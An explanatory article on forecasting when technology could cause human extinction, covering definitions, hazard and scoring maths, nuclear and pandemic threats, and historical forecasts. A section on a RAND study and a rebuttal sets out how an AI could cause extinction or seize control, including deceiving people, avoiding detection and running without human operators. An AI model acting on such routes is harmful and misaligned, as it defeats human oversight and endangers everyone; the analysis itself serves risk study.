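# Forecasting when technology could cause human extinction, and how reliable century-scale technology forecasts are

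## What it means to date an extinction-level capability

A technology is an extinction-level capability if it could kill every human being once someone used it or lost control of it. An asteroid could in principle also cause human extinction, but the debate has centred on technology since the first atomic bomb test in 1945. People have tried since the nineteenth century to forecast when an extinction-level capability would exist and whether humanity as a whole, a state, or a small group would hold it. Some extended measured trends, while others proposed general laws of progress, built mathematical models of invention, or asked experts. Their answers are hard to compare because forecasters have often used the same name for different events.

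### Extinction, catastrophe and existential risk

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use "extinction" only for the point at which no living member of the species remains. They treat the loss of fertility as a separate event, because humanity would still exist until the last person died, and linking the two events takes further assumptions about biology and technology. Two forecasters who agree on every fact could therefore give dates a human lifetime apart if one dates extinction from the loss of fertility and the other from the last death. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a looser definition, counting humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained.

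Extinction is also not always what people fear. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. She adds that *Homo sapiens* could disappear by evolving into, or giving way to, another intelligent and sentient species, which might not be a loss at all. A forecaster looking several centuries ahead therefore has to say whether genetically altered descendants count as survivors, though one looking only a few decades ahead can ignore the question.

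"Existential risk" is a broader term than "extinction risk." Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) applies it to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. This includes futures with billions of survivors, such as a permanent world dictatorship. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* limits the term to outcomes that result in human extinction. A probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense will therefore usually be higher than a probability of extinction, and to convert one into the other, a reader needs to know how much of the existential risk comes from futures with survivors.

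A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors, and the thresholds for it vary widely. The U.S. Code gives no number of deaths. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. The 2022 tournament set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, according to Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). With about eight billion people alive, that is roughly 800 million deaths, at least a hundred times the 2025 paper's figure.

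A precise definition can still be unusable. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum comments, Jhrosenberg reports that one forecasting project defined "unrecoverable collapse" as world output below $1 trillion a year, or a population below 1 million, continuously for at least a million years. Nobody could confirm such a collapse until the million years had passed.

### Four dates

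A claim that humanity "will be able to destroy itself by 2050" could refer to any of four events.

| Date | What happens | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Scientists establish that nature allows the technology | Theory, or a small experiment |
| First build | Someone makes a working example | A test that outsiders can verify |
| State use | At least one state could kill everyone with it | Estimates of stockpiles, reach and survival |
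| Small-group use | A few people, or one person, could do the same | Estimates of cost, skill and materials |

Nuclear weapons show how far apart these dates can lie. Bostrom counts the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. A possibility date may therefore have to be withdrawn if the belief behind it turns out to be false. Bostrom sees a much greater danger in the American and Soviet arsenals, which took years to build after the first bomb, but he does not count a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk. Even with the larger arsenals, he thought that humanity might survive an all-out nuclear war.

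A device that kills on a vast scale would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live dispersed across the planet in very different circumstances, and some would adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. They are writing about artificial intelligence, but the same demand applies to a bomb or a pathogen. Forecasts that go straight from a device's first construction to its use by a state usually omit this explanation.

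The gap between the dates when states and small groups could use a technology to cause extinction depends mostly on what the technology requires. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants that are easy to identify. Bostrom argued that mature nanotechnology (self-replicating, bacteria-sized machines) would need neither, so one malicious person might be able to end intelligent life on Earth. For such a technology, the two dates could be close together.

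A dangerous technology can be built before anyone sets out to show that it is possible. Australian researchers working on pest control accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse, a case Bostrom cites as a warning about engineered disease. A technology can also stop being an extinction threat, since a weapon that could kill everyone in one decade might fail against the defences of the next. Bostrom expected a dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and an effective defence against them. A full forecast would give both the start and the end of that period.

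### What makes a forecast checkable

The simplest forecast is a single year. It is easy to remember but hard to judge. If someone names 2040 and the capability arrives in 2043, whether they were right depends on a margin of error they may never have stated. A range with a stated probability is better. If someone gives many ranges at 80% confidence, about 80% of them should contain the event, though one range is little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. Cumulative probabilities are the most informative. They give the chance that something happens at least once by a given date, such as 10% by 2050 and 30% by 2100, and can stay level or rise for later dates but never fall. A single 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome, so assessing these forecasts also takes many of them.

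Whatever the form, observers must be able to recognise the event when it happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-authors apply the "clairvoyance test", which requires that a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what its words meant. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues asked in 1988 and 1997 which countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until its 1998 tests, so asking about declared status instead of the first explosion moves the answer by 24 years. "Available" is just as ambiguous for other technologies, and some assessors define it using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of maturity.

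### From a yearly hazard to a century

Forecasters often think in yearly risks and publish risks per century. The link is the compounding formula:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Here f is the hazard rate (the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet), T is the number of years, and P is the cumulative probability. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − f, so the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − f)^T. Subtracting this from 1 gives P, the chance that the event happens at least once in that time.

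If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the cumulative risk is 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two shortcuts that give the wrong answer. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Adding is nearly accurate when the risk is small. At 0.1% a year, the sum over a century is 10%, and the true figure is 9.5%.

The formula can also convert a risk over several centuries into a risk per century or per year. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 70% chance of surviving the next five centuries, which means a 30% chance of extinction. The fifth root of 0.7 is 0.931, so the equivalent constant risk is about 6.9% a century, or 0.07% a year. Dividing 30% by five gives 6%, which is too low because humanity faces the risk in later centuries only if it survives the earlier ones.

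All of this assumes that the hazard stays constant. This assumption fails for a technology that does not exist yet, because the hazard is zero until the technology arrives.

### Capability and risk

Suppose that an extinction-level capability is certain to arrive within 100 years and is equally likely to arrive in any one of them. Once it arrives, it has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. The chance of extinction by year 100 is then only about 5%, even though the capability is certain to exist by that year.

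If the capability arrives in year 10, humanity is exposed to it for 90 years, and the compounding formula gives a risk of 8.6%. Arrival in year 50 gives 4.9%, and arrival in year 90 gives 1.0%. Averaging over every arrival year gives about 4.8%. As a rough check, multiplying the average exposure of 50 years by the 0.1% annual risk gives 5%, which is slightly too high because multiplication ignores compounding.

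The risk depends more on the annual hazard than on the arrival date, so a forecaster could get the date exactly right and still badly misjudge the risk. If the capability arrived tomorrow instead of at some unknown point in the century, the risk would only double, to 9.5%. If the hazard were 1% a year and the arrival date stayed uncertain, the risk would rise to about 37%.

The hazard in turn depends on how many people hold the capability, which is why the small-group date should be estimated separately. If each holder had a 0.01% chance per year of using the technology (an invented figure) and holders acted independently, ten states would produce a combined hazard of about 0.1% a year, and a thousand small groups would produce 9.5%. Real holders are neither identical nor independent, but more holders would very likely still mean a higher hazard.

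The distinction also accounts for some disagreements. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a project with 22 participants, some sceptical about the danger from AI and some deeply concerned. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet the sceptics put the risk of disaster from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, while the concerned group put it at 25%. Different arrival dates can hardly explain most of that 250-fold gap, though Karger allowed that the two groups may have pictured different machines under the same definition. The sceptics doubted that the harm would come soon. Over 1,000 years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes, they gave 30% and the concerned group gave 40%.

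### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the events called 20% likely occur. This is a modest standard, because a forecaster can meet it without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score also reflects that ability. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

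If two of ten technologies arrive by a deadline, a forecaster who gave each a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated. The squared error is 0.8², or 0.64, for each of the two that arrived and 0.2², or 0.04, for each of the other eight, so the average is 0.16. A second forecaster gave 60% to the two that arrived and 10% to the rest. Those squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, and the average across all ten is 0.04. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, since everything rated at 60% happened, but scores much better because they gave higher probabilities to the technologies that arrived than to those that didn't.

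A score means little without a comparison, usually to the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Of the 42 nuclear questions that Tetlock and colleagues set, 5 (12%) were followed by a change of status within 25 years. A forecaster who had known that rate in advance and given it for every country would have scored about 0.105, and one who always predicted no change would have scored 0.119. Forecasters show skill only if they score lower than these. The rate also depends on which countries are in the sample. Adding Iceland and Fiji would have lowered it without any improvement in forecasting ability. Human extinction has never happened, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bostrom argues that anyone who looks back will find that their own ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was.

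The method also works poorly for small probabilities. If an event does not happen, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ in Brier score by less than 0.0001, even though the second is ten times the first.

Extinction forecasts pose a worse problem, because anyone alive at the deadline can only record that extinction did not happen. The penalty is therefore always the square of the stated probability, and a forecast of 0% always scores best. A rule designed to reward honest estimates ends up favoring someone who said 0% over someone who honestly said 5%. Bostrom made a similar point about betting in a footnote, where he remarked that only a fool would bet on extinction, since there would be no chance of collecting.

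Forecasts of capability avoid this problem. Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and North Korea's in 2006 settled questions that Tetlock had put to forecasters in 1988. The first build is the easiest to score because a test can demonstrate it. Nobody can demonstrate full-scale use by a state or a small group without causing the disaster, so a scorable question about either must specify a lesser sign that both sides accept beforehand.

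For questions whose outcomes won't be known for decades, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Forecasters then get feedback within days, and careless guesses lower their team's score. But the method measures agreement among good forecasters, so two teams that share a mistake will both score well.

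## Whether any existing technology has reached that level

Scientists have used calculations to check three ways nuclear weapons might kill everyone: igniting the atmosphere, poisoning the whole planet with fallout, and blocking the sun with smoke from burning cities. Only the answer about igniting the atmosphere is now undisputed. Researchers have since asked whether engineered pathogens, deliberate warming or artificial intelligence could also kill everyone.

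### Igniting the atmosphere

The feared reaction was fusion between nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If a bomb heated a pocket of air enough to start it, the energy released might heat the next pocket, and the reaction might spread around the planet. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. They compared the energy fusion would add to the heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so they called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor".

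Where they did not know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. They still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

The real margin was wider. According to another part of the abstract, which appears in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures. Even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the hot air would lose energy faster because its electrons would pass extra energy to light. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they still wanted further work because the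 argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Earlier versions of the calculation had cleared the way for the first atomic test in 1945. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had checked them, publicly discussed the danger of igniting the air in Bethe (1946), along with the fear that the Navy's planned tests would start a chain reaction in water. He later said he had never believed in the danger, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Outsiders could read Bethe's reassurance but could not check the safety margin until LA-602 was declassified in 1973. Far more powerful bombs have since exploded without igniting the air.

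### The cobalt bomb

Fallout was harder to rule out. In 1945 Los Alamos scientists estimated that 10 to 100 "super" bombs could poison the atmosphere, according to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earths Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) calculated how much radioactivity nuclear explosions would spread around the world, and warned that the result was probably accurate only to within a factor of 20. If that means 20 times higher or lower, the true value could lie anywhere in a 400-fold range. Reines was uncertain partly because he didn't know how well air mixes between the northern and southern hemispheres.

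In February 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned in a radio discussion that hydrogen bombs designed to spread long-lived radioactive cobalt could kill everyone on Earth. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, to check the claim. Arnold concluded later that year that the weapon was feasible in principle but would be enormous, and he was not sure that the fallout would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

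Arnold had the same doubt as Reines. To cause extinction, fallout has to be lethal even in the least contaminated inhabited place, which a lethal worldwide average does not guarantee. There is no public evidence that any state has built Szilard's weapon, a forerunner of the strategist Herman Kahn's "doomsday machine". If one accepts Arnold's verdict, the weapon has a possibility date of 1950, but it has no first-build date. A state could still build one. In the discussion of a forum post, *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, one contributor gave roughly a 3% chance that states would move to weapons with longer-lasting fallout within 70 years, and mentioned a Russian submersible system as a possible exception to their restraint so far.

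### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco and colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, proposed a threat from nuclear war that required no special weapon. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot would absorb sunlight and heat the air around it, which would keep it aloft for years while the ground below turned dark and cold. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that they predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. Larger studies later in the 1980s predicted less cold than the most extreme forecasts had, but still found that a war between the superpowers would cause catastrophic cooling.

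The most widely cited death tolls now come from Xia and colleagues (2022), and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also uses them in *Extinction of the human species*. Xia and colleagues fed the output of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed. Three of their scenarios show the range of death tolls.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War assumed | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
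|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Average temperatures over cropland fell by up to 1.5 °C in the smallest war and 14.8 °C in the largest. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C cooler than now during the last ice age. In the largest war, the calories harvested from the main crops fell by around 90% three to four years after the fighting.

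The model used the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion in the countries covered. Even if none of the 360 million people killed by the explosions were among the 5.3 billion left without food, about a billion would remain. This estimate is pessimistic in some respects, since Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a submission to a United Nations panel, describes later modelling in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, and perhaps all, of the famine deaths. Jehn sees no physical or technical obstacle to producing enough food, but it is uncertain whether governments would cooperate, and even smaller wars would severely disrupt trade.

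The famine model is also too optimistic because it leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet radiation that reaches the ground when smoke damages the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a regional war would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, a tiny number compared with the hundreds of millions of people the famine threatens. Effects on wild species could matter more, and Jehn cites one study in which a nuclear war would probably lead to a mass extinction. Most climate simulations of nuclear war stop after 15 to 20 years, so they cannot show whether the survivors would recover.

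Ross writes that researchers largely agree the planet would cool if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere. The main scientific dispute is whether it would. According to Jehn, published estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from too low for nuclear winter to high enough to guarantee it. University scientists have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have mostly found less. Teller, who had helped to dismiss the fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, argued in the 1980s that nuclear winter was too uncertain for anyone to know how the climate would respond.

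Neither side's work is easy to check. Jehn reports that outsiders cannot easily obtain the data and code behind a milder result from Los Alamos, and that many of the studies finding severe effects reuse the same few climate simulations.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review of the evidence by a committee of the American National Academies, did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own, left out fallout as instructed, and concluded that nobody could yet precisely quantify the outcome of a given war. It did question whether a war would be as large as earlier studies assumed. Its largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 150-million-tonne case, because it expects a country to use about half its arsenal and keep the rest to deter others. The United Nations panel should report in 2027.

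Most authors therefore do not conclude that a nuclear war would cause extinction, even when they accept the most severe cooling estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

### RAND's three routes

In May 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would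 try, and they counted only complete extinction.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the planet's farmland, and burning the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The asteroid comparison is reassuring but not decisive, because an impact of that size would itself threaten human extinction, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, although some scholars believe that some populations would survive.

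**Pathogens.** Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The report was more cautious and could neither establish that they were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The main reason for doubt was that some communities would isolate themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive.

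**Deliberate warming.** The team thinks ordinary climate change would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls deliberate warming a true extinction threat that could falsify the team's hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how an AI would help bring it about.

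This last finding is the study's closest example of an extinction-level capability that already exists, and it does not depend on AI. Industry can make the gases at scale, but nobody has produced anything close to the necessary amount, and anyone who tried would have to evade international monitoring throughout. If RAND is right, the possibility date has passed, but the first-build and state-use dates have not.

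An AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans, the team concluded:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

The attempt would fail without all four capabilities. The last is especially demanding because today's AI depends on power stations and data centres that would soon stop without staff, while the AI would still have to find the remaining survivors. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps by accident, but that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

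### Engineered pandemics

Published judgements on engineered disease differ more than those on nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. In 2017, the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged an engineered pandemic extremely unlikely to cause extinction but did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the coming century at 1 in 30. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since existential catastrophe includes more than extinction.

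Neither judgement implies that someone could kill everyone with a pathogen today. Ord's figure covers a hundred years of further progress in biology, so it depends both on when such a pathogen might become possible and on how likely an accident or attack would then be. The same is true of warnings about future organisms such as mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

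History gives some support to the sceptics. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics brought by Europeans killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but still left many survivors. These diseases were natural, however, and the concern is that engineered ones might combine properties that no natural disease does.

### Would anyone survive?

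The main reason to expect survivors is geographic. People live in almost every climate, and cold, fallout or infection would have to reach all of them to cause extinction. Islands in the southern hemisphere look especially safe from a northern war. In the model used by Xia and colleagues, Australia kept more food per person than other countries even in the worst case, mainly because its wheat grew well, and New Zealand also suffered less than most. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself through a nuclear winter on hardy crops. It assumes that all trade stops, including trade with Australia, and ignores food already waiting for export.

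Stockpiles help small groups much more than large ones. Jehn cites an estimate that the world stores enough food to feed everyone for about nine months. If a disease killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people, the same food would amount to 7,500 years' supply for the 800,000 survivors. Most of it would spoil long before then, and much of it would be far from the survivors, but they would have several years to start farming again.

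The first reply is that survivors might die out later. RAND accepts this, because a much smaller population without a working society would be more exposed to the next natural disaster. The added risk depends on how long recovery takes. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate, the risk over a 1,000-year recovery would be about 0.1%. If survivors were 100 times as vulnerable (an invented figure), it would be about 11%. Later extinction is therefore a serious objection only if survivors would be far more fragile than early humans were, or if human-caused dangers continued during the recovery. Survivors might be that fragile, since people used to modern supply chains lack many skills that early humans had.

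Several causes might also act together. According to the RAND report, a capable adversary might well combine methods, so that no single one had to reach everybody. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a pathogen would most plausibly contribute to extinction in combination with other causes. This possibility weakens any argument that rules out extinction from each technology separately, as RAND's analysis mostly does. It also makes it harder to date when the capability arrives, because no single invention marks its arrival.

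The most far-reaching reply is *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks. It argues that RAND tested the wrong event, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom need to kill a whole population; the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Islands and food stores would give little protection against an AI that did not stop, because they help people outlast a temporary disaster.

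A commenter on the piece objected that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone. The objection is a fair defence of RAND's study, but it does not show that humanity would survive a loss of control. The Rotterdam example shows how few deaths can bring about a surrender, but the Dutch survived the occupation. Control would lead to extinction only if the AI wanted everyone dead, which is the first item on RAND's list, or pursued some other aim without regard for human survival. Such aims are rare among people. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to make biological weapons, meant to spare its several thousand members.

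### Which thresholds have been crossed

Few dispute that states can already cause a global catastrophe if the threshold is a few million deaths. Even the smallest war in the famine model exceeds that from the explosions alone. It is less certain that states could kill 10% of humanity, the threshold used in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The largest war in the model directly kills 360 million people, only about 5% of the model's population, so passing 10% depends on famine, and therefore on disputed claims about soot.

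Most of these authors think that present nuclear arsenals could not cause human extinction. But the world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s, compared with about 12,500 in 2023, and many of the old ones were more powerful. States may therefore have been closer to an extinction-level capability in 1986 than they are now, or may even have had one and given it up.

This makes even an old forecast hard to score. Suppose someone in 1945 gave a 70% chance that an extinction-level capability would exist by 1990. If the judges count the arsenals of the 1980s as such a capability, the Brier score is 0.09. If they do not, it is 0.49, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Judges who accept a feasible design in place of a working weapon could cite the cobalt bomb and date the capability to 1950.

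An AI system meets RAND's test when it has all four capabilities, including the ability to run without people. The Observatory's test is met when humans lose control, which could happen earlier and with few deaths. A forecast of "extinction-level AI by 2040" could therefore be correct under only one of these tests.

Forecasters can remove some of this ambiguity by stating how few survivors count as extinction and how long after the disaster to count them, but they may still choose a number from which humanity could recover. The tournament would have counted humanity as extinct with 4,000 people left, though Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

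## Earlier forecasts of extinction-level weapons and what became of them

No existing weapon is clearly capable of killing everyone, so no past forecast of such a weapon has clearly come true. Most of these forecasts also contain a smaller, testable claim, usually that a new energy source or machine would arrive by a certain time. Those claims have a mixed record, and leading scientists made some of the worst errors.

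### From ironclads to atomic bombs

On 11 April 1862 the American writer Henry Adams, then a 24-year-old secretary in London, wrote to his brother about ironclad warships. A month earlier the Confederate ironclad *Merrimac* had destroyed wooden Union ships at Hampton Roads, Virginia, and Adams thought the British had just discovered that their own wooden navy was useless. He concluded that "before many centuries more" science would be the master of man, and that some day the human race might "commit suicide by blowing up the world". American Heritage's *Henry Adams’ Prophecy* (2024) reprints the passage. Today in Science History, which supplies the letter's date, prints a slightly different text from the scholarly edition.

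Only the first of those claims has a deadline, and it is vague. If "many centuries" means at least three, that deadline is 2162 or later. Adams named no weapon and no source of energy. He reasoned that one invention had just overturned the balance of naval power, so later ones might do far more. In the same passage he expected people to travel in space, which they first did 99 years later. He also thought they might change the Earth's rotation to share out the sunlight, which they have not done. In 1909 he tried to express the acceleration of science as a law that would give dates.

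The next forecasters could draw on measurements of radioactivity. Frederick Soddy, an English chemist who had worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, knew by 1903 that radium released far more energy than any chemical reaction. Historians quote him as telling British army engineers in 1904 that whoever learned to control the release would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. He gave no date, because nobody knew how to speed up radioactive decay. His *Interpretation of Radium* (1909), which drew on his public lectures, introduced a wider audience, including the novelist H. G. Wells, to the subject.

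Wells (1914) dedicated *The World Set Free* to Soddy's book and acknowledged that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. Early in the novel, a professor holds up a bottle containing about 14 ounces of uranium and tells his audience that it stores as much energy as 160 tons of coal. Splitting every atom in it would release as much energy as about 1,100 tonnes of coal. The professor's figure is about a seventh of that, but it concerns ordinary radioactive decay, and nobody discovered fission until 1938. He also says plainly that there is no known way to make the uranium release its energy faster.

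In Wells's novel, a chemist sets off radioactivity in a speck of bismuth in 1933, the first atomic engine enters industry in 1953, and atomic bombs fall on Paris and Berlin in a war that begins in 1956. The real dates were close. In January 1934, Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced that they had made ordinary elements radioactive. The Soviet Union connected a nuclear power station to its grid in 1954, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

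Wells's bombs are less like the real ones. An airman throws them over the side of an aeroplane by hand, and each keeps exploding, losing half its power every seventeen days. Wells also imagined that a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city, so that "any little body of malcontents" could use it. In his forecast, then, small groups could use a city-destroying weapon almost as soon as states did. More than eighty years after the first real atomic bomb, no small group is known to have built one, largely because the materials are so hard to make.

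By his own account, Wells deserves little credit for the dates. In a preface written in 1921, he called himself "rather a slow prophet" and admitted that war aeroplanes had arrived about twenty years before an earlier book of his had predicted. He had put events late partly to avoid shocking sceptical readers, partly to hedge, and partly to give his chemist time to work. He added that 2056 might do as well as 1956. He did not forecast extinction in the story, where the survivors of the war set up a world government, but in the preface he warned that a world of separate sovereign states might "destroy our race altogether".

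### Churchill and Haldane

In *Shall we all commit suicide?*, published in *Nash's Pall Mall Magazine* in September 1924, Winston Churchill wrote that humanity now had the tools to "unfailingly accomplish its own extermination" (Churchill, 1924). This was false, because the aircraft, explosives and poison gases of the time could not have come close to killing everyone. A few pages later he described a war that would cause "an immeasurable diminution of the human race", which is a global catastrophe but not extinction.

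His evidence was the campaign the Allies had been preparing for 1919, which would have used thousands of aeroplanes and new gases but was cancelled by the armistice. He also had scientific advice from Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford professor, and the International Churchill Society (2013) calls the essay the first product of their friendship. League of Nations officials issued it as a pamphlet in the United States, and more than 250,000 copies went out within two weeks.

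The essay's specific guesses were more accurate than its main claim. Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day have the force of a thousand tons of cordite. The Hiroshima bomb, 21 years later, had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, though it weighed more than four tonnes. He asked whether explosives might fly to a city without a pilot, and German V-1 flying bombs began to hit London in 1944. He also suggested that electrical rays might stop car engines and bring down aeroplanes, but such rays played no part in the next war.

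In his 1931 essay *Fifty Years Hence*, Churchill described two ways to forecast. The first is to find a past period that resembles the present and expect similar events to follow, and the second is to extend recent developments into the near future. He thought that change since the early nineteenth century had made the first method useless, and that the second worked only for science and its inventions, not for how people would react to them.

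Winston Churchill's 1931 essay "Fifty Years Hence" was nearly right about the energy in the atom. It said that fusing the hydrogen in a pound of water into helium could drive a thousand-horsepower engine for a year. The modern figure is about sixteen months. Churchill wrote that scientists lacked only "the match to set the bonfire alight", and that his readers' children might live to see explosives that could annihilate whole nations. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and within another decade the two superpowers had arsenals capable of such destruction.

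The peaceful half of the forecast has proved less accurate. By 1981, fifty years later, nobody had built a fusion engine, farmers still grew crops in sunlight, and nobody was breeding specialised human workers under glass, which he had thought might well be possible by then. Much of the difference between the two halves is probably because a bomb has to release its energy only once, while an engine has to hold the reaction steady for years.

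The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was more doubtful about atomic energy. In *Daedalus*, a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1923 and published as a short book, he recalled watching a new star appear and wondered whether it might be an inhabited world whose scientists had carried out "a too successful experiment" with radioactivity. He gave no date or probability for the same thing happening on Earth. He doubted that atomic energy would ever be profitable, and suggested that in four hundred years England might run on windmills, with their energy stored as hydrogen. Commercial nuclear power began about thirty years after his talk. His boldest dated prediction, from his own field, was that in 1951 scientists would produce the first child grown entirely outside the womb. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, after a normal pregnancy.

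### Rutherford and Szilard in 1933

By 1930 some eminent physicists thought Soddy had frightened people for nothing. Robert Millikan, an American Nobel laureate, wrote that year in *Scribner's Magazine* that the danger was a myth and that nature had built-in safeguards against such a disaster. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called talk of power from atoms "moonshine" at a scientific meeting in Leicester.

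He had good experimental grounds. Physicists in his own laboratory had split lithium nuclei with fast protons the year before, and each successful hit released far more energy than the proton had carried. But protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, and almost all the protons missed. The apparatus used much more energy than it produced, and firing more protons would only have increased both.

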